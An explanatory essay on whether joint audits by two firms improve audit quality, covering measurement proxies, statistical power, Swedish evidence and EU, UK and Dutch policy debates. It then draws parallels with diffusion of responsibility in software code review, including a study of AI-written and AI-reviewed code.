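Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its operating cash flow. Suppose a company with €200m of assets reports a profit of €18m and an operating cash flow of €14m, so its accruals are €4m. To judge whether that is normal, researchers look at similar companies. The widely used Jones model of 1991 relates accruals to sales growth and to plant and equipment. Growing sales leave customers owing more money, which raises accruals. Plant and equipment lower them, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. A simplified version for one industry might be

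normal accruals = 0.10 × sales growth − 0.05 × plant and equipment.

If the company's sales grew by €30m and it has €80m of plant and equipment, its normal accruals are €3m − €4m = −€1m. The abnormal part is therefore €5m, or 2.5% of assets.

But this company may simply give its customers longer to pay than its competitors do. If the right figure for its sales growth is 0.20, its normal accruals are €2m and the abnormal part falls to 1% of assets, even though the accounts and the audit are the same. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues acknowledge that these models have limited power to detect manipulation.

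The proxy also mixes the auditor's work with the manager's honesty. If one manager overstates profit by €1m and the auditor misses it, €1m remains in the accounts. If another overstates profit by €10m and the auditor has €8m of it removed, €2m remains. The second auditor did far better, but its client's accruals look worse. Some frauds do not change accruals. If a company secretly lends a customer the money to pay for a fake sale and disguises the loan as an investment, profit and operating cash flow rise by the same amount.

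The earnings-target test, which checks whether too many results fall just above a target such as last year's profit, doesn't require an estimate of normal accruals. But an auditor can't always prevent such results. A manager may reach the target by cutting the advertising budget, which is legal and leaves the accounts accurate. A company that would otherwise miss a €20m target by €0.1m needs only a tiny adjustment, which an auditor may have found and judged immaterial. The test also misses managers who inflate profits well beyond the target.

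### Warnings and corrections

A going-concern opinion is the auditor's own decision, so it is better evidence of the auditor's behaviour than the accounts are. Researchers usually count how often auditors give this warning about companies in financial distress. This count mainly measures reporting. Managers dislike these warnings, and Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues explain that an auditor who depends on the client's goodwill is less likely to issue one.

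An auditor who issues more warnings isn't always better. Suppose 20 of 100 distressed companies will fail within a year. One auditor warns about 15 companies, 12 of which fail. Another warns about 30, 16 of which fail. The second auditor misses four failures instead of eight but raises 14 false alarms instead of three. Which auditor is better depends on how much damage a false alarm does, and a warning can itself frighten lenders into withdrawing their money.

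When Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues reviewed the research in 2013, no joint audit study had used going-concern opinions to measure audit quality, mainly because these warnings were rare in the small markets studied. The larger European sample that Biswas and colleagues used in 2026 reduces that problem, but going-concern opinions are still of little use for judging audits of healthy companies.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is stronger evidence that an audit failed. It doesn't show whether the auditor missed the error or kept quiet about it. It also requires somebody to discover the error later:

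restatement rate = share of accounts with a surviving error × chance that someone finds it later.

Suppose material errors survive in 5% of single audits, and someone later finds 30% of them. The restatement rate is then 1.5%. Now suppose errors survive in only 4% of joint audits, but the second firm raises the chance that someone later finds them to 50%. The restatement rate is then 2%, higher than for single audits even though the joint audits were better.

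### What a higher fee pays for

Researchers use fees as a rough guide to effort because audit firms keep their costs private, but fees also depend on risk. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a report for the Dutch finance ministry, notes that each joint auditor may charge extra for the risk of having to pay for the other's mistakes. Ratzinger-Sakel and her co-authors add that auditors sometimes do extra work without billing for it.

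Fieldwork can fall while the audit fee stays the same, as the French example showed, or even while the fee rises. Suppose a single auditor spends 1,000 hours testing the accounts and charges €100 an hour, or €100,000. Two joint auditors spend 900 hours on testing and another 200 on coordination and on learning the client's business twice. They charge the same hourly rate, plus €10,000 for the added risk. The fee rises by 20%, to €120,000, while testing falls by 10%.

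Free-riding might even raise the fee. A Danish study of 2005 to 2008, summarised by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, found no general difference in fees between joint audits and audits by one big firm. But joint audits cost more than audits by one big firm when a small partner received less than a quarter of the total fee. Perhaps the small firm contributed little and the big firm had to spend more to make up for it.

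Estimates of the extra cost of a joint audit also vary widely. Most of the audit firms that Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted put it at 5% to 20%, while some clients said 30% to 40%, or even 50%. A study for the European Parliament estimated a difference of 53% for non-financial public-interest entities and 162% for financial ones. Coordination between two firms seems unlikely to explain the highest of these figures.

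### What inspectors can and can't see

Inspectors come closest to observing effort, because the auditors' files contain information that never appears in published accounts. *Joint audit – a means to reduce bias and enhance scepticism in financial statement audits* (Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam, 2016) describes British inspections between 2009 and 2014 in which inspectors found auditors who looked for evidence to support managers' claims instead of challenging them. They also found firms that had accepted conflicting judgements from clients in similar industries.

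But counts of findings are hard to compare across types of audit, because joint auditors must follow all the usual standards and some extra ones about dividing and reviewing the work. If auditors fail 10% of requirements in both types of audit, an inspector will find an average of two failings when checking 20 requirements in a single audit and 2.5 when checking 25 in a joint audit, even though the auditors were equally careful.

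Inspectors' standards may also change over time. Richins, Trotman and Yang (2024) ran an experiment to explain why oversight bodies kept reporting so many failings even though other evidence suggested audits were improving. Inspectors who see fewer serious failings may start to record smaller ones. If so, the number of findings could stay the same while audits got better.

### When "no difference" means very little

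Even a good proxy needs a large sample, because accruals vary a lot between companies for reasons unrelated to the audit. Suppose abnormal accruals have a standard deviation of 8% of assets, and a study compares equal numbers of companies with joint and single audits. Researchers normally want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time. The smallest difference that meets this standard is about

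2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ companies in each group).

| Companies in each group | Smallest difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9% of assets |
| 100 | 3.2% |
| 400 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |

A study with 100 companies in each group could reliably detect a second auditor's effect on accruals only if it were about 3.2% of assets or more. The true effect is probably much smaller. If one company in ten overstates its profit by 5% of assets, and joint auditors remove half of that, the average difference is 0.25% of assets. Detecting it reliably would take about 16,000 companies in each group. A study with 100 in each would get a significant result less than 6% of the time, and about a quarter of those results would point in the wrong direction.

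Researchers can reduce the unexplained variation by adjusting for company size and other differences. They can also follow each company for several years, although five years of data on one company are less informative than one year of data on five companies. The smallest studies are still weak. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, one Egyptian study that found better accounts under joint audits had 16 companies with joint audits and 16 without.

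Low statistical power also distorts reviews of the research. *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?* (Velte, 2017) reviewed 21 published studies by counting significant results in each direction, which ignores the size of the estimates. Suppose joint audits reduce abnormal accruals by 1.3% of assets, and ten studies each compare 100 jointly audited companies with 100 others. On average, only two studies would detect the effect. A reader counting significant results might conclude that joint audits don't work, but combining the data from all ten studies would reveal the effect about 95% of the time.

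Dijkgraaf and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies showed no effect on audit quality. When results conflicted, the reviewers gave more weight to articles in influential journals, but a journal's influence is a poor substitute for the precision of an estimate. Their review is still evidence against very large benefits, which should have been detectable even in fairly small studies.

### Sweden's volunteers

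A larger sample can't correct for differences between companies that choose two auditors and those that choose one. This problem matters most in Sweden, where joint audits outside the financial sector are voluntary and common enough to study. *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012), the Swedish study of 2001 to 2007 mentioned earlier, contains the best-known results in favour of a second auditor.

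The study analysed listed and private companies separately. Companies with joint audits had lower abnormal accruals, better credit ratings and a lower predicted risk of insolvency, and they recognised bad news more readily in their accounts. Audit fees were highest for joint audits, lower for audits by a single Big Four firm and lowest for audits by a single smaller firm.

Zerni and colleagues used propensity score matching to make the comparison among private companies fairer. They estimated how likely each company was to choose joint auditors, given characteristics such as its size and finances. They then matched each company that had joint auditors with one that had a similar estimated likelihood but used a single Big Four firm. The matched groups were similar in some important ways. For example, about 27% of the joint audits were of companies with negative operating cash flow, compared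 with 26% of the single audits. Sweden had too few listed companies for close matches, so the evidence on listed companies relies on ordinary statistical adjustments.

Matching can't account for characteristics that researchers don't observe. Suppose careful companies have abnormal accruals of 2% of assets and careless ones 5%, whoever audits them. If 80% of the companies with joint auditors are careful, but only half of those with a single auditor are, the averages will be 2.6% and 3.5%. The joint audits look better even though the second auditor contributed nothing. Matching on size and cash flow removes this gap only if researchers can tell from them which companies are careful.

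The bias could also go the other way. Swedish law lets minority shareholders ask a county authority to appoint a second auditor if the request is supported by a tenth of the shareholders, or by the holders of a third of the shares represented at a general meeting. Shareholders are most likely to use this right when they distrust the people in control. Second auditors would then go to companies with worse accounts, and a simple comparison with other companies would understate their benefit. Research cited by Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found that Swedish companies were more likely to have joint auditors if they had strong minority shareholders, but also if their directors owned shares.

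Two of the results look weaker on closer inspection. Among listed companies, the test for recognising bad news showed no statistically significant difference between joint audits and audits by a single Big Four firm. The insolvency forecasts came from a credit agency that considered each company's accounts, late payments, board and ownership. A good forecast may therefore reflect a well-run company with stable owners, and owners also influence the choice of auditors.

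The Swedish results show that companies with two auditors can have good accounts, and the lower accruals among matched companies are stronger evidence than a simple comparison would be. But the results are weaker evidence of what would happen if every company had to hire a second auditor, because a company that volunteers presumably wants the extra scrutiny and may give both auditors the time and access they need.

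It's also unclear whether the second auditor has to come from another firm. *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners* studied listed Finnish and Swedish companies whose audits had two lead partners instead of one. These audits may have been better without costing more. The benefit came from partners who worked in the same office and had demanding clients. When the partners worked in different offices, quality was no different than with one partner, and fees were slightly lower. Partners in the same office can probably see each other's effort more easily, which would discourage free-riding. But these companies weren't assigned two partners at random either.

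### Measuring what auditors do

None of these proxies shows how much work each joint auditor did or how its effort changed when it began sharing the audit. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues recommended seeking access to audit firms' files and records of hours. In the fee example above, such records would show that testing fell by 100 hours even though the bill rose. They would be most useful if they separated fieldwork from the cross-review. Even then, hours would not fully measure the work, because an hour from an experienced partner is worth more than an hour from a trainee, and a careless reader can spend as long on a file as a careful one.

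A laboratory experiment can assign auditors at random, which deals with selection. In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019) gave 47 senior auditors and partners from one Big Four firm in the Netherlands the same task of judging whether a company could stay in business. Each worked under a joint audit, an internal review or no review.

Hoos and colleagues found that the auditors in the joint audit group were the least sceptical. Among the 33 participants who correctly answered questions testing whether they understood their situation, the average scores were 3.14 for a joint audit, 2.11 for no review and 1.23 for an internal review, with higher scores meaning less scepticism. The pattern was similar among all 47 participants, and the difference between the joint audit and internal review groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

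This is some of the most direct evidence that having a joint auditor can make an auditor less demanding. But it doesn't show that the auditors did less work. All three groups considered the same number of facts and took about the same time. Participants also said how many hours they would charge the client, and their answers did not differ significantly between groups, although some complained that the question was unclear.

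Participants in all three groups said they felt highly accountable to their own firm and to outsiders such as regulators, with no significant differences between the groups. This seems to count against the explanation that joint auditors expect to share the blame. Another possible explanation is that an internal reviewer has more influence over an auditor's career than a partner at another firm does.

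The experiment was also small, with about 16 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of around one standard deviation or more. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The participants came from a Big Four firm, and those firms generally oppose joint audits. The experiment did not measure the final result of a joint audit, in which a second firm could challenge an overly trusting judgement before both signed the report.

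*Compliance in Teams* reports a laboratory experiment that separated making a decision with someone else from sharing its consequences, which usually go together in a joint audit. Teams of two broke the rules substantially more often than individuals did. Sharing the consequences caused the difference, while deciding together had no overall effect. This fits the idea that a smaller stake weakens the incentive to behave well. But the participants were choosing whether to follow a rule when an audit might catch them, not auditing anyone themselves, so the result is better evidence about the honesty of people who share a penalty than about how hard they would look for somebody else's mistakes.

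## The European debate over requiring joint audits

The European Union considered making joint audits compulsory before researchers had produced most of the evidence described so far. Many banks had needed state support during the financial crisis despite clean audit reports, and in October 2010 the European Commission (2010) published a consultation document, called a Green Paper, to ask what should change. The Commission suggested that large companies might have to hire a consortium of audit firms, including at least one "non-systemic" firm, small enough that its collapse would not disrupt the whole market.

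The Commission made this suggestion in its chapter on market concentration. In most member states, the Big Four earned over 90% of the fees for auditing listed companies. The Commission hoped that mid-sized firms would gain experience and a reputation by working on large audits alongside a bigger firm. It also wanted audits to continue if one of the big networks collapsed, as Arthur Andersen had. The other firm in each pair could keep working until the company found a replacement.

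The idea that two auditors would do a better audit than one became prominent in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011). The *Impact Assessment* argued that a second auditor would reduce errors, and that an auditor who expects a rival to read its file would be more sceptical of the client.

### Which pair of auditors suits which aim

To increase competition, a joint-audit rule has to require a mixed pair of one Big Four firm and one smaller firm, because large companies may otherwise choose two Big Four firms. But in Deng and colleagues' model, a mixed pair gathers weaker evidence than one big firm alone.

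If one joint auditor collapses, continuity requires that the other be able to take over. According to the European Commission, PwC received 91% of the fees for auditing the Michelin tyre group in 2009, and a smaller firm, Corévise, received 9%. If PwC had collapsed, Corévise would have known the company but would probably have struggled to audit it alone. The two firms split the fees for the parent company evenly, so the audit looked balanced by the parent's fees but very unbalanced by the group's.

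The Commission argued that mixed pairs would also do better audits. It feared that two Big Four firms would trust each other's reputation too much and review each other's work too lightly. Lobo and colleagues' results on goodwill write-downs in France later gave some support to this concern about free-riding. But the Commission also acknowledged that a small firm might lack expertise and follow its partner's instructions. A rule that avoids one of these risks increases the other, unless the smaller firm is nearly as capable as the bigger one.

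Measures against free-riding can also hinder competition. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Guo and others of a country switching from single audits to mandatory joint audits. In the model, the Big Four would lose some clients, mostly to the largest of their rivals. Requiring every pair to include a firm from outside the Big Four would increase this loss only slightly. Requiring an equal split of the work would reduce the smaller firms' gains, presumably because large companies wouldn't trust them with half the audit and would hire two Big Four firms instead.

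A French-style rule on balancing the work could therefore shut out some of the firms the Commission wanted to help. However, a model like this probably assumes that companies' opinions of audit firms won't change. If so, it doesn't account for the Commission's main hope that companies would come to trust smaller firms after seeing their work.

### Who wanted the rule, and why

The Commission received 688 replies to the Green Paper. The audit profession sent 59% of them, including more than 200 identical ones from Germany, and investors sent only 18, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Responses Green Paper Audit Policy* (2011), so counting replies is a poor way to judge public opinion. *Analysis of the EU Consultation on the Green Paper "Audit Policy"* (2011) found that most respondents, including public authorities, opposed the Commission's proposals in general. The table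 shows what the main groups thought of compulsory joint audits.

| Group | Position | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Against | Audits would get worse and firms would coordinate badly; smaller firms with a guaranteed share of the market might have less reason to grow |
| Mid-sized and small audit firms | Strongly for, if each pair included a smaller firm | France has one more large competitor than other countries; 16 of Denmark's 64 largest public companies still chose joint audits |
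| Companies | Mostly against | Costs would rise by 15–20% and work would overlap, though some thought collusion with managers would become harder |
| Investors | Divided, with many against | Costs would rise and responsibility would be diluted |
| EU committees of securities and insurance supervisors | Against using joint audits to reduce concentration | The bigger firm in a mixed pair would do the work |
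| Academics | Against compulsion, for a voluntary option | Gradual improvement is better than a radical remedy |

The investors' worry that joint audits would dilute responsibility is closest to the free-riding argument. The supervisors had a similar concern, since a small firm that leaves the audit to its partner doesn't check the partner's work or learn much from it.

The mid-sized firms' evidence was mainly about competition. One said it had won joint audits in France, Denmark, Cyprus and Belgium at companies where it would have had little chance of becoming the sole auditor. This shows how such a firm can gain clients, but not whether those clients got better audits. The Danish figure can also support the other side, because it means three-quarters of those large companies had dropped their second auditor within about five years.

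The companies' cost estimate was higher than the Commission's figure of 5% to 10% for the extra work. But even a 20% increase would be little money for a very large company. The Commission cited audit costs of about 0.04% of turnover at large companies, so a company with sales of €10 billion would pay €4 million for its audit, and a 20% increase would add €800,000. The cost objection was much stronger for smaller companies, whose audits are expensive relative to their sales.

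Supporters pointed to France, whether their main concern was audit quality or competition. H3C told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that the Big Four held 55% of the audits of French public-interest entities in 2018, compared with an EU average of 70%. But H3C also said that French legislators had introduced the rule in the 1960s mainly to make companies' finances more transparent and reduce fraud. The rule didn't prevent mergers, which cut the number of main audit firms in France from eight to five between 1997 and 2003. H3C had not empirically studied how the rule affected quality or fees, so its support rested largely on experience and argument.

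### How a requirement became an incentive

The European Parliament responded to the Green Paper in September 2011. It accepted that joint audits could bring more firms into the market but asked the Commission for a thorough impact assessment, according to Parltrack's *Audit policy* (2011).

Ten days later, a leaked draft of the Commission's law still included compulsory joint audits. According to Agence Europe's *Possible joint auditing and compulsory rotation of auditors in 2015* (2011), the rule would have applied to the ten biggest listed companies in each member state, if they were worth over €1 billion. One of the auditors would have needed a market share below 15%, unless the company had objective reasons to choose otherwise. Some multinationals doubted that smaller audit firms had the expertise.

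The Commission dropped the requirement before it published the proposal on 30 November, so it never sent Parliament and the member states a formal proposal for compulsory joint audits. According to Agence Europe's *Commission scales back its plans* (2011), Michel Barnier, the commissioner in charge, said he had faced strong criticism of the practicalities, "notably from countries that have tried it in the past". Denmark was the obvious example of such a country.

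In its impact assessment, the Commission scored compulsory and voluntary joint audits equally for increasing companies' choice of auditor, but rated the voluntary version as more cost-effective. The equal score is hard to justify because fewer companies take part in a voluntary scheme, which partly explains its lower cost but also gives smaller audit firms fewer chances to win work.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) offered companies an incentive to use joint audits rather than requiring them. Companies would normally have to change auditors after six years, but could wait nine if they had two or more. Negotiations took more than two years. Parliament's legal affairs committee had a draft report in September 2012, and the member states were still discussing a compromise text in July 2013.

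The final law, Regulation 537/2014, set a basic limit of ten years on how long a company can keep the same auditor. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if it has joint auditors after the first ten. The Commission had wanted to let companies with joint auditors keep them 50% longer than other companies could. Under the final law, a joint audit allows only 20% more time than a tender does, and member states need not offer the extension.

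The limit on how long an auditor can serve is meant to stop auditors from growing too comfortable with a client. Rewarding joint audits with a longer appointment makes sense if the two auditors keep each other alert, but if they have learned to rely on each other, it gives them longer to do so. A company can reduce this risk by replacing its auditors at different times, so that one firm knows the business while the other takes a fresh look. The Commission saw this as an advantage of joint audits.

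The incentive seems to have had a small effect. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019), in *EU Statutory Audit Reform*, a study for the European Parliament, found that joint audits became slightly more common after the reform, but only in member states that offered the longer term. In the financial sector of those states, the share of companies with joint audits almost doubled. Those states may already have favoured joint audits, so the law may not explain the whole increase.

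Willekens and colleagues also found that the Big Four's market share fell in countries that applied the rotation rules strictly, especially in the financial sector. Making companies change auditors may therefore help smaller audit firms without requiring joint audits. However, market concentration across the EU hardly changed.

### Private interests on both sides

Audit firms had a lot of money at stake. If a company pays €5 million a year for its audit and must give 30% of the work to a smaller firm, the smaller firm may gain up to €1.5 million a year, largely at the expense of a Big Four firm. The wider reform also caused bitter disputes. According to the European Commission, Antonio Masip, who led Parliament's work on the Green Paper, told a committee meeting that a member of a Spanish audit firm had threatened him.

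In *Struggle over joint audit*, Lesage, Ratzinger and Kettunen tested whether the audit firms' public arguments were true. The Big Four said that joint audits would cost too much, while their smaller rivals said that joint audits would be better. The researchers reasoned that if the evidence supported neither claim, both sides were probably defending their own interests. Their early results for Denmark supported neither claim. When they compared similar French and German companies, they found no difference in audit quality but higher fees in France. They did not attribute the higher fees to joint audits, because the two countries' rules differ in other ways, such as France's ban on auditors selling other services to their clients.

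They concluded that both sides' arguments had more to do with private interests than the public interest. They may well be right, but the test is weak evidence for this, because a small study can miss a real effect and people can sincerely believe a false claim. The published version of the Danish study also linked joint audits to higher fees, which gives some support to the Big Four's complaint about cost.

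The firms' arguments aren't wrong just because they serve the firms' interests, but the lobbying is a good reason to give little weight to their predictions of costs and benefits, especially when they made those predictions without providing the data behind them.

### Britain chooses to divide the work instead

A House of Lords committee said in 2011 that it was not entirely convinced joint audits would produce better accounts. It added that if Britain adopted them to reduce market concentration, at least one firm in each pair should come from outside the Big Four.

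In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, recommended requiring joint audits for most large companies. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the CMA argued that smaller firms would gradually build capacity by auditing parts of Britain's biggest companies, and that audits would improve in the long run. It cited France as evidence that a country could require joint audits without seriously harming quality.

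Critics replied that the CMA was relying on theory. One of them, Siddiqui, pointed out that there was very little evidence that joint audits, or more competition between audit firms, improve quality. There was much more evidence that joint audits raise fees. The CMA was therefore asking companies to accept a likely rise in fees for an improvement in quality that might not happen, although the lack of evidence doesn't show that audits would get worse.

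After consulting on the recommendation, the government proposed "managed shared audits" in 2021. Companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, would have to invite a firm from outside the Big Four to bid for the audit of one or more subsidiaries. A Big Four firm could still audit the group as a whole. The British audit regulator expected smaller firms to gain clients and fees this way and eventually take on large audits alone. The plan was still a proposal in October 2021.

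The British plan is a form of divided audit, so it avoids the free-riding that arises when two firms sign one opinion. The smaller firm alone would sign the subsidiary's audit report, so it couldn't leave that work to another firm. But the plan also gives up the main advantages of a joint audit. No second firm would challenge the big firm's judgements about the group, and none could easily take over the group audit if the big firm failed. The big firm might also rely too heavily on the smaller firm's work. The plan is therefore best suited to increasing competition.

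### The Dutch look for evidence first

The Netherlands also considered requiring joint audits. In 2018 its financial markets regulator said that they might improve quality but could create new problems, and called for more research. It suggested studying one version, a peer review in which a firm not involved in the audit would examine it before the auditor signed. The auditor would remain clearly responsible for its opinion, but the reviewer would have little reason to look carefully unless it also faced some penalty for missing a serious error.

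In 2020 a government-appointed committee found too little justification for compulsory joint audits but recommended further study. This led to the review by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, who added interviews, questionnaires and expert workshops to their survey of the research. Of the national regulators they consulted, only the French one clearly favoured joint audits. The Spanish regulator was somewhat positive, mainly because it thought they might increase competition in the long term.

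None of the academic experts at their workshop recommended compulsory joint audits as a general rule. They advised against using them to improve the technical quality of audits, although outsiders might have more confidence in accounts that two firms had signed. They also saw no evidence that more competition would improve audits. They thought the case for a requirement depended on circumstances, such as whether a sector was especially risky or a Big Four firm was in danger of collapse. They suggested that strengthening companies' audit committees might work better.

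## Diffusion of responsibility in software code review

Researchers who study joint audits have few records of how much work each auditor does. Software companies keep something close to such records for code review. In code review, a programmer proposes a change, one or more colleagues read it and comment, and the programmer revises it until someone approves it.

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) explain that Google's review tool logs every time someone opens a proposed change, views the edited lines, comments or approves the change. Researchers can therefore see who reviewed a change, when they started and roughly how long they spent on it. The logs don't reliably show how many errors reviewers found, because programmers tend to fix problems without recording them. In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird found that 87% of reviews at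 the chip maker AMD listed no defects, although the tool had a field for them.

Reviewers at a company usually have the same employer as the programmer and are rarely penalized for missing a bug. Code review is therefore closer to an audit firm's internal second review than to a joint audit.

### The seizure experiment

People may do less in a group without calculating that they can rely on the others. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on 72 students in New York. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One of these supposed students then seemed to have an epileptic seizure. Some students thought only they could hear it, while others thought one or four other people could hear it too. They could not tell what anyone else was doing.

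The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that at least one person in a real group of that size would have reported the seizure before it ended, if each person had decided independently.

| Other people listening | Reported before the seizure ended | Average response time | At least one person reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
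| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each student was much less likely to act in a larger group, but with more people present, the chance that at least one would help was almost the same. The victim was harmed mainly by delay. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with none of those who thought four others were listening.

Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share the responsibility for acting and the blame for not acting, and can assume that someone else is already helping. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The students in Darley and Latané's experiment said the other listeners had made no difference to what they did.

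*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations and when the bystanders knew each other. Code reviewers usually know each other, which should weaken the effect, but a bug in a colleague's code seldom feels like an emergency.

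### Telling diffusion from calculation

Deliberate free-riders weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. With diffusion of responsibility, people may do less without any such calculation, because they don't feel that the job is theirs. Both explanations predict that each person does less when more people are checking, so the number of reviewers alone can't be used to distinguish them.

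A reviewer who deliberately free-rides should do less work next to a skilled colleague than next to a careless one, and more if a missed bug would cost her a bonus. Diffusion of responsibility should depend more on whether it is clear whose job the review is. A company could test these predictions by randomly varying the second reviewer's skill, the reward for finding bugs, and whether a request names one person or a whole team.

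In their experiment, Darley and Latané told some students that the other person listening was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. If bystanders calculate whether to act, these students had more reason to leave the problem to him. Yet all five women in this group reported the seizure they overheard, compared with 62% of women paired with an ordinary bystander. A group of five is too small to settle whether bystanders calculate in this way.

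A manager's best response depends on why reviewers put in less effort. Larger stakes should reduce calculated free-riding, while naming one responsible person may be enough to reduce diffusion of responsibility.

### How many reviewers teams use

Rigby and Bird compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google. A change typically had two active reviewers, even at Microsoft, where programmers usually invited three or four. Further reviewers added few comments, and Rigby and Bird concluded that two reviewers find an optimal number of defects.

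Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes made at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median change had only one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter had more than one. The median review took less than four hours, compared with about 15 to 20 hours in the projects Rigby and Bird had studied. Having only one reviewer may have sped up reviews by making it clearer who should act, but Google's changes were also smaller, which would shorten them anyway.

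At Google, unlike in the earlier projects, changes with more reviewers received more comments on average. This doesn't rule out free-riding, because if one reviewer leaves four comments and two reviewers leave six between them, the total rises although each reviewer contributes less. Larger changes also attract more reviewers and more comments. Many comments have nothing to do with bugs, since Google introduced code review mainly to make code easier to understand. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 programmers about a recent review, only two said the comments had found a bug.

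### Naming one person

A review request sent to a whole team creates something like the volunteer's dilemma, because one member's review is enough and each can wait for another to do it. Many teams at Google avoid this with software that assigns each request to one member, taking members in turn.

*The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) found that between 16% and 66% of proposed changes had at least one invited reviewer who never responded. The more people a programmer invited, the more of them failed to respond, and the study suggests that they may have been relying on each other. But this pattern can also occur without free-riding. If everyone ignored a fifth of all invitations, regardless of who else received them, the chance that at least one person didn't respond would be 20% with one invitation and 67% with five. A better test is whether each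 person's own response rate falls as the number of invitations rises. Even that wouldn't prove free-riding, because some people may not respond when a colleague has already done the review.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a much stronger test at Meta, where programmers often ask a team to review a change without naming anyone. In a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers, half continued to do this. For the other half, the software also assigned one reviewer, picked at random from the three it rated most suitable.

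Naming a person reduced the time that changes spent in review, including the wait, by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly. One programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, so the researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those took.

Two other trials at Meta had no significant effect on the time in review, unlike the trial that gave one person the job. One improved the software's suggestions about whom to ask, and the other steered requests towards less busy colleagues.

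The trial is good evidence that unclear responsibility delays reviews, but weaker evidence about how carefully people read. Rigby and colleagues did not report how many bugs reviewers found or missed, and a reviewer can look at a page for ten minutes without thinking hard about it. The trial also can't separate diffusion of responsibility from calculated free-riding, because naming a reviewer makes clear both whose job the review is and whom to blame if it goes wrong.

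### Why buggy code can have more reviewers

The main reason to add a second reviewer is to catch bugs that the first one misses, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study in which more than half of reviews missed bugs, and changes with few reviewers were more likely to have problems that slipped through. But it also cites research finding that files with security vulnerabilities tended to have more reviewers than other files. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, found a similar pattern among developers. Files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release.

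This doesn't mean that extra reviewers cause vulnerabilities, because programmers ask more people to look at changes that worry them. Rigby and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft sometimes brought in colleagues once a change looked risky. Suppose 10% of routine changes contain a bug and one reviewer catches half of these, leaving 5% with a bug. If 40% of risky changes contain a bug and two reviewers catch three-quarters of these, 10% still have one. The risky changes are then twice as likely as the routine ones to have a bug after review, even though the second reviewer reduced the share with a bug from 20% to 10%.

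*The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* advises programmers not to invite many reviewers, partly because another study linked more invitations to more defects. Risky changes may attract more reviewers, which could also explain that link, so it is a weak basis for the advice.

The bias can also run the other way. A neglected part of a program may have few reviewers and also few programmers who understand it, so its bugs may not result from the lack of reviewers. The same problem affects a finding in the 2021 literature review that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Review may have prevented bugs, or people who skip reviews may be careless in other ways too.

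Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many people review each piece of code. Rigby and Bird cite an experiment at Lucent, a telecoms company, in which two reviewers found as many defects as four. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of finding a given defect, two would find 75% of defects and four would find 94%. The larger teams could have done no better because reviewers were free-riding, or because they tended to find the same defects.

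Who reviews the code may matter more than how many people do. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that the Lucent researchers concluded that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found. Varying the review process made hardly any difference.

### When AI writes the code and reviews it

Companies now use AI both to write code and to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 asked its programmers to use AI to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The table shows approximately how reviewing changed.

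| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50% | 50% |

He and colleagues conclude that automated review replaced part of human review, which sounds like crowding out. But the number of changes also roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes as before without comment, so a smaller share of their reviews included comments.

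Overload explains this at least as well as free-riding does. Still, reviewers without an AI reviewer to rely on might have made more time for the extra work, or insisted that the company slow down. The study can't rule out free-riding because it follows one company that increased its use of AI for writing code and for reviewing it at the same time.

The share of the company's code changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in software quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and any damage that builds up slowly.

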